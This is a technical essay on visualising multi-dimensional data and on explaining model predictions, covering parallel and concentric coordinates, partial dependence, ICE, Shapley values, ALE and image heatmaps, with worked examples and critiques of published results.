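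Separate colours for the two cases would solve this, but people usually colour by class, which helps only if the cases belong to different classes. Smooth curves also help. If each curve's slope at the middle axis is half the difference between the case's third and first values, the curves for (1, 5, 1) and (9, 5, 9) are level there and turn back, while those for (1, 5, 9) and (9, 5, 1) have slopes of 4 and −4 and cross. But nobody could follow hundreds of curves through the same value.

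Shifted Paired Coordinates are less prone to this confusion, because the paths of two cases meet at a dot only if the cases agree on both attributes of a pair. A related plot, Collocated Paired Coordinates, draws all the pairs on the same two axes, so even a single case can be ambiguous. The case (1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2) goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), back to (1, 1), and to (2, 2) again. The case (2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1) starts at (2, 2) and produces the same two dots and the same two arrows. The graphs are mathematically different because their dots come in a different order, but the drawing shows this only if its arrows are numbered.

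### At least 583 repeated lines in every gap

The Wisconsin breast-cancer data are the usual showpiece for these plots. The set has 699 records, and the 683 with no missing values comprise 444 benign and 239 malignant cases. Each of the nine attributes is a whole-number score from 1 to 10. (Another Wisconsin set, with 569 cases and 30 attributes, goes by the same name.)

Each axis has ten possible scores, so at most 10·10 = 100 different segments can join two neighbouring axes. Each of the 683 cases adds one segment between them, so at least 583 segments are repeats. Across all eight pairs of neighbouring axes, at least 4,664 of the 5,464 segments, or 85%, are repeats. A larger screen, thinner lines or another order of the axes can't change this, because the repeated segments coincide exactly.

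So the plot shows which pairs of neighbouring scores occur, but not how often. If all 800 possible segments are present, the plot could come from 100 cases, one of the form (a, b, a, b, a, b, a, b, a) for each choice of a and b, or from all the billion different cases that nine such scores allow.

Random scores would come close to the minimum of 583. If every segment were equally likely, 683 cases would fill 99.9 of the 100 places on average. Real scores are spread unevenly, so they fill fewer places and repeat more.

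Colour makes this worse, because the class drawn last covers the other wherever they share a segment. *Self-service Data Classification Using Interactive Visualization and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) includes a plot of these data with the red class on top. An easy check is to plot the data twice, with a different class on top each time. Every segment that changes colour belongs to both classes, and the number of such segments shows how much of the apparent separation comes from the order.

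Shifted Paired Coordinates have 100 positions for each pair of attributes and 10,000 possible segments between neighbouring pairs, so 683 cases could be drawn without any two sharing a segment. The graphs still cover one another so much that Kovalerchuk and colleagues used a program to search for patterns.

### Measuring overplotting, crossings and clutter

The simplest measure of occlusion counts the pixels on which more than one mark falls. Ellis and Dix (2006), in *Enabling Automatic Clutter Reduction in Parallel Coordinate Plots*, estimate it without looking at the image. Let S be the number of pixels in a region, M the number of points that the lines put there (a line counts once for every pixel it crosses), and p = 1/S. If the points fall at random, the share of inked pixels that hold more than one point is

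(1 − (1 − p)^M − M·p·(1 − p)^(M−1)) / (1 − (1 − p)^M)

In the numerator, the first power is the chance that a pixel stays empty, and the next term is the chance that it gets exactly one point. The result is about 42% for 10,000 points on a grid of 10,000 pixels, and about 5% for 1,000 points on the same grid.

The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In the example with 10,000 points, 42% of the inked pixels hold several points, but 63% of the points share a pixel with another point, and 37% of the points lie under another one. Calling a plot "40% occluded" therefore requires a definition. Ellis and Dix (2006), in *the plot, the clutter, the sampling and its lens*, compared three occlusion measures for parallel coordinates and found that they were related by a simple probability model. Lines don't fall at random, so their later method splits the region into bins and applies the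 model to each. They report that this is very fast and nearly as accurate as a full count.

Ellis and Dix define clutter by occlusion. Their definition leaves out plots in which every line is partly visible but the lines cross so often that nobody can follow them. In *Pargnostics*, Dasgupta and Kosara (2010) compute separate measures for each pair of axes: the number of line crossings, the angles at which lines cross, how strongly lines converge, and overplotting, all at the resolution of the display.

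Two cases a and b cross between axes 1 and 2 if a is higher on one axis and b on the other, that is, if

(a₁ − b₁)·(a₂ − b₂) < 0

If no values are tied, the number of crossings therefore measures correlation. Kendall's tau, a standard correlation statistic, is 1 − 2·(crossings)/(pairs of cases). Four cases form six pairs. If the second attribute falls steadily as the first rises, all six pairs cross and tau is −1. Flipping the second axis then removes every crossing without changing the data. A high count can thus mean a clear negative relationship. The lines are most tangled when about half the pairs cross and the attributes have little to do with each other.

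The number of crossings also depends on whether one counts cases or visible lines. The 683 breast-cancer cases form 232,903 pairs, and about half of these would cross between two attributes that were unrelated and had no ties. But only 100 distinct segments can appear in the gap between two attributes, and only 2,025 pairs of those segments cross.

Vision researchers have ways to measure clutter in any image. Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues compute how much colour, contrast and orientation vary in each small area. They reason that a new item is hard to notice where these features already vary a lot. This score is useful for measuring how cluttered a whole screen is, but it can't be used to tell whether the 583 repeated segments matter, because a segment looks the same whether it represents one case or fifty.

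### What each remedy gives up

*Random Sampling as a Clutter Reduction Technique to Facilitate Interactive Visualisation* (Ellis, 2008) compares ways to reduce clutter on eight criteria, including whether a technique avoids overlap, keeps marks in their true positions, lets a reader tell individual lines apart and shows how many lines overlap. These goals conflict, so the right technique depends on whether the reader is looking for one particular case, a typical case or a rare one.

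Reordering the axes loses the least information, because every value stays in its place on its axis. Nine axes have 181,440 different orders, not counting mirror images, and trying them all soon becomes impossible as attributes are added. Dasgupta and Kosara treat each pair of axes as independent of the rest, which makes the search fast and lets it include upside-down axes with almost no extra computation. Other researchers have used genetic algorithms or the order of the tests in a decision tree. But a program that minimises crossings will pick the 8 pairs out of 36 that are most strongly and positively related, after any flips. A reader who doesn't know this may conclude that all the attributes rise and fall together. No order reduces the repeated breast-cancer segments below 583 per gap.

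Transparency does show repetition. If each line has opacity α, then k lines on top of one another reach an opacity of

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α = 0.1, one line has 10% opacity, 20 overlapping lines have 88% and 50 have over 99%, so 50 lines look the same as 300. With α = 0.01, 50 lines reach 39% and 200 reach 87%, but a single line is practically invisible. A setting that separates the common paths therefore hides the outliers. Where two classes overlap, their colours also blend into a third, which the reader has to interpret.

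A density plot avoids the limit by counting the lines at each place and showing the counts on a colour scale. For the breast-cancer data, this amounts to eight ten-by-ten tables of counts, which might be easier to read than the plot. The counts are exact, but the plot no longer shows the lines of single cases, so a reader can't follow a case past the next axis. For example, two copies each of (1, 5, 1) and (9, 5, 9) still look the same as two copies each of (1, 5, 9) and (9, 5, 1).

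Random sampling draws only some of the cases. Ellis recommends it for exploration because the user does not have to decide in advance which data are important. His software can sample inside a movable lens and adjust the rate to keep the density readable. Common patterns survive in roughly the right proportions, but rare ones may disappear. A group of five unusual patients has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being missed entirely by a 10% sample, so it helps to draw several samples and look for what changes. The breast-cancer plot also needs heavy sampling to clear it. A 10% sample contains 68 cases, which would fill only about 50 of the 100 places in a gap even if their scores were random.

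Bundling bends each cluster's lines towards the cluster's centre between the axes. *An Edge-Bundling Layout for Interactive Parallel Coordinates* credits McDonnell and Mueller with bringing this to parallel coordinates and notes that it frees screen space. The values on the axes can stay exact, but the slopes between them no longer show how two attributes are related. Bundling also makes clusters look more distinct than they are, because the bending creates the empty space between bundles. If the clustering algorithm split one group in two by mistake, the plot will show two separate bundles.

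A summary can replace the lines altogether. In *DSPCP*, Nguyen and Rosen assume that the relationship between two attributes is roughly linear among similar cases. The lines for such cases then meet at a point, which their display uses to show the relationships and how consistent they are. They note that modified parallel coordinates tend to emphasise some kinds of relationship over others. That presumably applies to their own design wherever the relationship isn't locally linear.

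Filtering removes cases by a rule, such as "only malignant" or "only scores above 5". It solves the problem if the question is about the cases that remain, but a reader who sees only the filtered plot may take it for the whole data set. In *High-Dimensional Data Classification in Concentric Coordinates*, Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025) repeatedly set aside the breast-cancer cases that a threshold on one attribute could classify, until fewer than 10% were left. A plot of those remaining cases has at most 68 lines and is useful for studying the cases that are hard to classify, but it can't be used to judge how separate the classes are.

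Interaction is the only remedy on this list that fully resolves the confusion between (1, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 9). When the user clicks on a segment, the program can highlight the whole case or list all the cases that share the segment. Firat (2022) writes that interaction can be crucial for reducing ambiguity in dense plots. But interaction doesn't work on paper and shows only what the user thinks to click on. The interactive tools in *Self-service Data Classification* also let users tilt axes by 30 degrees and stretch their scales, which separates some lines. The paper reports that interaction alone did not completely separate the classes and that data with 166 attributes were hard to display.

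### Tests with readers

It is hard to know how much these remedies help without testing them on people. Ellis compared them by criteria partly because he considered user studies of such displays problematic.

Grishin and Kovalerchuk tested star plots with people. A traditional star has one axis per attribute, all radiating from a centre, and joins the values into a closed outline. Their version, the CPC star, draws each pair of attributes as one dot, so it needs half as many dots. Kovalerchuk and colleagues report in their survey that people were better at finding patterns with CPC stars than with traditional stars or parallel coordinates, first with 48 and 96 attributes and later with up to 192. They attribute this to the smaller number of dots.

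The explanation is plausible, but the survey gives no error rates, times or numbers of participants, so a reader can't tell how large the advantage was or whether chance explains it. The inventor of the CPC star was also one of the experimenters, which is common in this field and a good reason to want a replication. Each star is also drawn separately on the page, so the experiments test how well people recognise a complicated shape. A good result would not show that CPC stars are readable when hundreds of cases overlap.

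### One image per case

Drawing every case separately removes the occlusion between cases but leaves 683 pictures to look at. In *Deep Learning of 2-D Images Representing n-D Data in General Line Coordinates*, Dovhalets, Kovalerchuk and colleagues (2018) used a convolutional neural network to examine the pictures. They drew them in GLC-L, a member of the GLC family that represents each attribute as a slanted segment whose length is the attribute's value, and joins the segments end to end. The 97.22% accuracy that the survey cites for breast cancer comes from this paper.

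The researchers used 10-fold cross-validation, in which the network trains on nine tenths of the cases and classifies the remaining tenth, ten times, with a different tenth held out each time. An accuracy of 97.22% means about 19 errors in 683 cases. Calling every case benign would score 65%. The researchers also gave the raw numbers to a simpler network of the same general type, which reached 96.92%, or about 21 errors. A difference of two errors could easily be due to chance. The images also had an advantage, because the researchers tried ten sets of angles for the segments and reported the best.

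Results on the other data sets were mixed.

| Data set | Attributes | Raw numbers | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll, flat | 2 | 72.50% | 97.43% |
| Swiss roll, 3-D | 3 | 96.18% | 97.55% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 96.92% | 97.22% |
| Red wine | 11 | 60.65% | 60.93% |
| White wine | 11 | 55.91% | 60.76% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 18 | 73.75% | 69.04% |
| Digits 0, 1 and 2 | 484 | 99.53% | 92.93% |

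The images did worse on the two data sets with the most attributes, where a picture would be most useful. They did much better on the flat Swiss roll, an artificial spiral, probably because the competing method was weak, since an image of the two numbers in each case adds no information to them.

Accuracy also depended on line thickness and image size. On one data set, very thin lines gave an average accuracy of 63%, while thicker lines gave 73%. With images of 300 by 300 pixels, the network failed to train and average accuracy fell to 51%. The values behind the images were the same each time, so a lossless drawing doesn't guarantee that a person or a network can use the information in it.

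These small images were probably not lossless. Kovalerchuk and colleagues claim losslessness only for uncompressed images. If the nine segments stand straight up and the longest possible chain has to fit into 50 pixels, each attribute gets fewer than 6 pixels, and one step on the ten-point scale is about 0.6 of a pixel. Slanted segments have slightly more room, but neighbouring scores would still be hard to distinguish. Dovhalets and colleagues also shrank the breast-cancer images to 25 by 25 pixels, which halves the room for each attribute, and accuracy was 98.54%, so the network evidently didn't need the exact scores.

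They found a likely reason by looking at the images themselves. In a sample of the pictures, the chains of one class reached higher than those of the other. A threshold on the height of the highest point put practically all the cases on the correct side. All the segments point upwards, so the highest point is the end of the chain, and its height is

x₁·sin Q₁ + x₂·sin Q₂ + … + x₉·sin Q₉

where Qᵢ is the angle of segment i. This is a weighted sum of the nine scores, in other words a linear model. Here the attributes at least share a ten-point scale, which makes their weights easier to compare than those of metres and kilograms.

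People noticed the height by eye, which counts in favour of the pictures. The discovery makes the network unnecessary for these data, but it doesn't explain the network, because a rule that agrees with a model on nearly all cases may still differ from what the model computes. To test whether the network relies on height, one could draw chains that end at the same height but take different routes, and see whether its answers change. For data without such a simple rule, the network would still need an explanation.

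### Circles instead of parallel lines

Concentric coordinates bend each attribute's axis into a circle around a common centre. Each value is plotted by its distance clockwise from the top of its circle, and lines link a case's values from the innermost circle to the outermost. Researchers introduced the plot in 2010 to find unusual traffic in computer networks, and Williams and Kovalerchuk adapted it for classification. They present it as a compact, lossless plot with less occlusion.

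Williams and Kovalerchuk give only one number for overlap, and it comes from the 2010 version, which joined the circles with curves that could go round in either direction. That version had over 15% fewer crossings than parallel coordinates, but they write that the reduction was often too small to reveal hidden patterns. Their additions include rotating, resizing and reordering the circles. They show before-and-after pictures of these changes but don't measure occlusion or test the pictures with readers.

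A plot with fewer crossings can hide just as many lines. On circles, each attribute in the breast-cancer data still has ten possible positions, so there are only 100 pairs of positions to connect between neighbouring circles. If the same two scores always produce the same line, at least 583 of the 683 lines between two circles repeat another, just as in parallel coordinates.

Circles also create problems. If a scale fills the whole circle, its lowest and highest values land on the same spot at the top, so a score of 1 would look like a score of 10. The scale has to stop short of a full turn for the plot to be lossless. With nine evenly spaced circles, the innermost is a ninth as long as the outermost, so the first attribute gets the least room. The software can join the last value of a case back to the first, because people recognise closed shapes more easily, but the extra lines add to the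 occlusion. Williams and Kovalerchuk acknowledge this and let the user switch the lines off.

Their strongest measure is an algorithm they call Occlusion Removal. It finds positions on the circles that only cases of one class pass through, keeps those with enough cases, marks them with larger dots and deletes the connecting lines of those cases. This makes the plot of a well-known set of 150 iris flowers visibly clearer. But the plot was lossless because of the lines. Without them, dots at 1 and 9 on one circle and at 3 and 7 on the next could stand for the cases (1, 3) and (9, 7) or for (1, 7) and (9, 3).

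Another of their ideas seems more useful. The user rotates the circles until one chosen case becomes a straight vertical line, so any bend in another case's line shows a difference from it. Williams and Kovalerchuk do this with the average benign case in the 30-attribute Wisconsin data and its 15 nearest neighbours. With only 16 lines, little is hidden, and a doctor could compare a new patient with the most similar earlier ones, attribute by attribute. The user can do the same in parallel coordinates, without circles, by sliding each axis up or down until the chosen case's line is level.

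## Charts of feature importance and feature effects

Charts of feature effects and feature importance show how a model responds to the attributes of its cases, also called features. A lossless drawing shows every attribute of every case, but not the model's response. An effect chart draws the model's output as a curve over the values of one attribute, and an importance chart shows each attribute's importance as a bar. Most of these charts use domain terms, so a doctor can easily read a curve of predicted risk against blood pressure. But the methods lose information when they reduce each attribute to a single curve or bar, because they average over the other attributes or divide up effects that belong to several attributes jointly.

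### One curve for everyone, or one for each case

Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is the model's average output if every case had the same value v for one attribute. The computer writes v into that attribute's column in every row of the table, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, other attributes of case i)

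Repeating this for a series of values gives a curve.

Suppose a model computes f = x₁x₂, and x₂ is equally often +1 and −1, independently of x₁. Then PD(v) = ½·v + ½·(−v) = 0 for every v. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, even though changing x₁ changes the output in every case.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) presents the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws f(v, other attributes of case i) as a separate curve for each case i. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the example, the ICE plot shows lines with slopes of +1 and −1.

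They found the same problem in data from a clinical trial. The 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and the model predicted their depression scores after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other attributes. Partial dependence was flat, so the two treatments looked equally good. But for individual patients, the predicted difference between the treatments ranged from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally favoured therapy for married patients and the drug for unmarried ones.

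These curves describe the model, but actual patients may not differ in this way. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment did not interact with any other attribute, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who is guessing has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. Goldstein and colleagues considered the real plot easy to spot for the depression trial, but much harder to spot in a similar test with white wines. The test is fair only if the viewers have never seen the real plot, so the people who made it can't be the viewers.

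ICE plots show the individual curves that averaging hides, but many curves clutter the chart. Goldstein and colleagues drew curves for only a fraction of their 5,000 wines, and *VINE* (2019) notes that the curves cover one another as the number of cases grows. Shifting all the curves to start from the same point makes differences in slope easier to see. Colouring the curves by a second attribute, such as marital status, can show what causes the differences, but someone has to guess which attribute to use.

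### What Shapley bars add together

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players. For a model, the players are the attributes, and the "profit" is the difference between the output for one case and the average output. Let v(S) be the average output when the attributes in the set S keep the case's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The attributes join S one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. An attribute's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

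φⱼ = Σ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain attribute j, and d is the number of attributes. A bar chart of the φⱼ explains a single prediction.

With 79 attributes, the formula for a Shapley value has 2⁷⁸ terms. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) gave a fast way to compute these values exactly for models built from decision trees, as part of their SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) framework. For other models, programs usually estimate the values by sampling.

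Two very different models can have the same bars. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with mean zero, and take the case (1, 1).

| | f = x₁x₂ | f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Average output, only x₁ fixed at 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average output, only x₂ fixed at 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output, both fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
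| Output if x₁ becomes −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the product, the attribute that joins first changes nothing and the second gets the full credit of 1, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. In the other model, each attribute gets 0.5 whatever the order. A reader can't tell from the bars whether the output will drop by 2 or by 1 when x₁ falls to −1. In the product, this fall also changes the bar for x₂ from 0.5 to −0.5, although x₂ stays the same.

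The usual chart of global importance averages the absolute values of the bars over many cases. If x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 equally often, every bar in both models has length 0.5, so the two global charts are also identical. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that averaging the signed values would be useless because they cancel to zero, while the averages of absolute values no longer sum to any particular quantity.

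Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per attribute mixes the attribute's own effect with its interactions. They also offer SHAP interaction values, a square grid with each attribute's own effect on the diagonal and the interactions elsewhere. For the product at (1, 1), the diagonal cells are 0 and the other two are 0.5 each. For (x₁ + x₂)/2, the diagonal cells are 0.5 each and the other two are 0. The grid distinguishes the two models, but with 79 attributes there are 3,081 pairs to check.

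### A mortality score of 4

Kovalerchuk and colleagues criticise a chart from Lundberg and colleagues' paper in which, by their reading, a mortality score of 4 is the sum of one number for each of four named attributes (2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2). Lundberg and colleagues present such charts as a way to show how the model works. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call this one a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction, because a user who gets only the four numbers can't tell why to accept them, what they mean in medicine, or why adding them makes sense.

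The objection to adding the four numbers is the weakest. All four are in the unit of the score, so the chart doesn't add blood pressure to temperature. They are also Shapley values, which always add up to exactly the output minus a baseline, the average output. If the four numbers add up to the whole score of 4, either the average score is 0 or someone has left the baseline out of the sum.

Readers need to know that baseline to interpret a bar. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the score for each year of age, and the patient is 65. The bar for age is 0.1·25 = 2.5 if the baseline is a population with an average age of 40, but −0.5 if it is the patients on a ward with an average age of 70. Both bars are correct, but age seems to raise the risk in one chart and lower it in the other. Readers also need to know the score's unit. If the score is the natural logarithm of a death rate, a bar of 0.5 means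 the rate is multiplied by about 1.65. If the score is the number of deaths per thousand people, the same bar means half an extra death per thousand.

The survey is right that the four numbers alone are of little use to a doctor. Their exact sum is also weak evidence for them, because giving all 4 points to one attribute would be exact too. Lundberg and colleagues justify their choice by consistency, which requires that an attribute's bar not shrink if the model changes so that the attribute contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. Among methods that assign additive credit, only Shapley values satisfy this along with exactness and a trivial third condition. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but a doctor considering treatment wants to know how the risk would change if blood pressure fell, and the bars don't show that. Even data scientists tend to read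 too much into the bars.

### Measuring hidden interactions

An effect chart is safer to read if it comes with a measure of how much interaction it leaves out. The best-known measure is Friedman's H-statistic, which *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes as the fraction of variance in a partial dependence plot of two attributes that their separate curves don't explain. If x₁ and x₂ both have mean zero, this fraction is 0% for (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 100% for x₁x₂, because both separate curves for x₁x₂ are flat.

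The H-statistic has to be computed for each pair of attributes. Zhu and Apley instead compare two measures of importance for each attribute. The main effect is the variance of the attribute's average curve, and the total effect also includes its interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, x₁ has a main effect of 0 and a total effect of 1 in the product x₁x₂. In the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, both effects are ¼. A large gap between the two effects shows that an attribute interacts with others, but not which ones.

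Neither measure shows how the attributes interact. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* therefore sorts interactions in single predictions by type. It distinguishes attributes that can substitute for each other from those that switch another's effect on or off, and detects when an attribute's effect has changed direction. The user doesn't have to know which other attribute is involved. In the depression trial, the important interaction is a change of direction, because it means the better treatment for one patient is the worse one for another.

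### Splitting the chart by region

If a curve averages over groups that respond differently, an analyst can draw one curve per group. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a criterion for choosing the groups, or regions. Within each region r, let Hᵣ² be the average squared gap between the effects for individual cases and the region's average curve. No single curve can have a smaller error there. If Pᵣ is the share of cases in the region, the attribute's total is

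Σᵣ Pᵣ · Hᵣ²

In the product x₁x₂, where x₂ = ±1 and x₁ has variance 1, the total for x₁ is 1 without a split. Splitting by the sign of x₂ reduces it to 0, while splitting by an unrelated attribute leaves it at 1. The paper also proves that the best-fitting model built from such regional curves has an error of at most d times the sum of these totals over all d attributes, so splits that reduce the totals also lower this bound.

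Averaging within regions can also distinguish models whose Shapley bars look the same. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the possible inputs into regions, for example with a decision tree, and averages only over the region that contains the case. In the region where x₂ = 1, the product is x₁, so its bars at (1, 1) are 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0. The other model becomes (x₁ + 1)/2, with bars of 0.5 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5. The bar for x₂ is 0 in both because x₂ doesn't vary within the region. The chart must therefore name the region, or the reader will think that x₂ is irrelevant.

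*Regional Explanations* (2026) tested explanation methods in settings where the right answer was known. Shapley values for single cases could fail even when the attributes were independent and there was no estimation error. So could LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of one case. The paper's alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much the model's error grows within a region when an attribute is removed. The method assumes that the attributes' effects roughly add up inside each region, so it depends on finding regions where this holds.

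Even the number of regions can change the result. *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) used nine test functions to study an index of how much attribute importance differs between regions. An odd number of regions could keep unusual behaviour near the centre in one region, while an even number split it between two and lowered the index. Using more regions often lowered it too. The paper recommends trying several numbers, particularly for black-box models. A published chart should then report the results for every number tried, since an analyst could otherwise pick the split that looks best. Small regions also leave few cases to average over. Eight equal regions in the depression trial would have about 20 patients each.

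### Patients who could not exist

Partial dependence can also mislead when attributes are correlated. To find the average prediction at age 3, the computer changes every patient's age to 3, including those who are 180 cm tall and take blood-pressure tablets. The training data contain no such patients, so the curve partly shows how the model extrapolates. Shapley values have the same problem if the program combines one patient's values with another's as though the attributes were independent.

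*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against using partial dependence when attributes are highly correlated, interactions are strong or the data set is small. Much medical data meets at least one of these conditions. The guide recommends adding ICE curves or drawing separate curves for the values of a second attribute. Both help to show interactions, but ICE curves, like partial dependence, still use predictions for patients who could not exist.

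In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) tested partial dependence on 200 cases whose x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal. The true output was x₁ + x₂², and a decision tree with 100 end nodes learned to predict it. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values, because the tree overestimated the output where x₁ is small and x₂ is large, a combination that no case had. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 fresh samples with some noise, and for many of them partial dependence was too inaccurate to be useful.

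Averaging only over cases whose real x₁ is close to the value on the axis avoids impossible inputs but attributes the effect of x₂ to x₁. Since x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, the curve for x₁ would look like x₁ + x₁² instead of a straight line.

Apley's accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems. The computer divides the range of x₁ into intervals with about the same number of cases. For each case in an interval, it runs the model with x₁ at the upper edge and again with x₁ at the lower edge, keeping the other attributes as they are. It averages the differences within each interval and adds up these averages from left to right:

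ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, others of i) − f(zₖ₋₁, others of i)] − constant

The index k runs up to the interval that contains v, i runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the interval's edges. The constant centres the curve at zero. In Apley's example, each difference is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁, so x₂ cancels and the curve is correctly a straight line. ALE was close to the true effect for the tree and all 50 neural networks. It also needs two runs of the model per case, compared with 50 for partial dependence at 50 values.

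ALE still averages over cases. For the model x₁x₂, when x₂ is +1 and −1 equally often, its curve is as flat as that of partial dependence. If x₁ and x₂ follow standard normal distributions with correlation ρ, partial dependence stays at 0, but ALE gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, which is U-shaped when ρ is positive. (The average of x₂ at x₁ = z is ρz, which integrates to ρz²/2. Apley's paper omits the division by 2.) Neither curve shows that the sign of x₂ determines whether the output rises or falls with x₁. Apley advises against interpreting such curves on their own when interactions are strong. An ALE curve for age also doesn't show how the prediction changes as one patient grows older, because its left end comes from young patients and its right end from old ones.

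One variant of Shapley values holds some attributes fixed and varies the others only as they vary among cases with the same fixed values. This avoids most impossible inputs, but it can give a bar to an attribute that the model ignores. Zhu and Apley calculate the effect for a model that uses only x₁, with weight β, when x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ. If importance is the average squared Shapley value, x₁ gets (1 − 3ρ²/4)·β² and x₂ gets ρ²β²/4. With ρ = 0.9 and β = 1, that is 0.39 for x₁ and 0.20 for x₂. Treating the attributes as independent gives the correct values, 1 and 0, but requires the model to extrapolate. An auditor may want to know that x₂ carries information about x₁, but the bar for x₂ misrepresents what the model computes. Lundberg and colleagues' software offers both approaches for tree models, so a chart should state which one it uses.

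Respecting the correlations can also make important attributes look unimportant. Take a linear model with weights of 3, 3 and 1, in which all attributes have variance 1 and only the first two are correlated, at 0.95. Changing x₁ while the others stay fixed gives the output a variance of 3²·(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.88. The variance is the same for x₂ but 1 for x₃, so the attribute with the smallest weight ranks first. Zhu and Apley propose an importance score based on ALE to avoid this, and report more reliable rankings under strong correlation in their own tests.

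### Models built to fool the chart

Because these methods query the model about inputs that never occur, someone can build a model that behaves differently on such inputs. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how to do this for partial dependence. The manipulated model is

a(x) = (1 − c(x)) · f(x) + c(x) · g(x)

The function c detects whether an input looks real (0) or artificial (1). Real applicants for a loan get the original prediction f(x), so the model's accuracy hardly changes. The artificial rows used to draw the chart get g(x), which the manipulator chooses to produce the desired curve. The model can therefore penalise one group of applicants while its partial dependence on group membership is flat. The trick needs correlated attributes, because if group membership were independent of everything else, the altered rows would look like real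 applicants and c couldn't detect them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the same weakness in LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reuses their set-up to test a new explanation method. The models predict reoffending, crime or loan repayment with a rule based only on race or gender, and a harmless "foil" attribute serves as a decoy. The test compares the importance that each explanation assigns to race or gender, to the foil and to everything else. The experimenters wrote the rule, so they know which attribute should have the longest bar.

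A viewer can look for such manipulation in an ICE plot. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's real value on its curve with a dot, because the rest of the curve may be extrapolation. In one of their simulations, the curves rose steeply where both attributes were positive, although no case had positive values for both. In a manipulated model, many curves would probably jump close to their dots, where the output switches between f and g. ALE should be harder to fool if its intervals are narrow, because its inputs then stay close to real cases. An auditor can also avoid artificial inputs by comparing the model's outputs for real applicants of different races who are otherwise closely matched, although there may be few such pairs if there are many attributes.

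## Heatmaps on images and how to test them

A bar chart of importance works for a few dozen named attributes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and none of them means anything by itself, so nobody could use a chart with one bar for each. A heatmap shows each score at its pixel's position in the image. The viewer can see at a glance whether the high scores are on the animal or on the grass behind it, but a wrong heatmap can look just as clear as a right one.

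### How a program computes the heat

Let S be a network's score for one class, say "boat". The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which is how fast S would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel. But a gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose S equals a pixel's value x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the pixel to zero would reduce S from 1 to 0.

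Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x̄, usually black, and averaging the gradients on the straight path to the real image x:

heat of pixel i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the path

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the heat is 2·½ = 1, the whole score. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image to remove speckle. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU (a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero).

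Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 3, they receive 2 and 1. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

Class activation methods stop earlier. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids A¹, A², and so on, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM gives grid k a weight αₖ, the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over its cells, and computes

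heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ)

The program then enlarges the result to the size of the image. If the grids have 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the soft blobs in such a heatmap come from the enlargement.

In blanking, a program covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how far the score drops. This needs no access to the network's internals. *Attention Without Grounding* used 256 runs for each chest X-ray.

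Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, have a method of their own. At every layer, attention weights determine how much each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers:

R_L = ½·(A_L + I)·R_(L−1)

Here A_L holds the attention weights of layer L, and I stands for the copy of each patch that skips the layer. The class score S doesn't appear in the formula, so the heatmaps for "boat" and "water" are identical.

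### What one number per pixel leaves out

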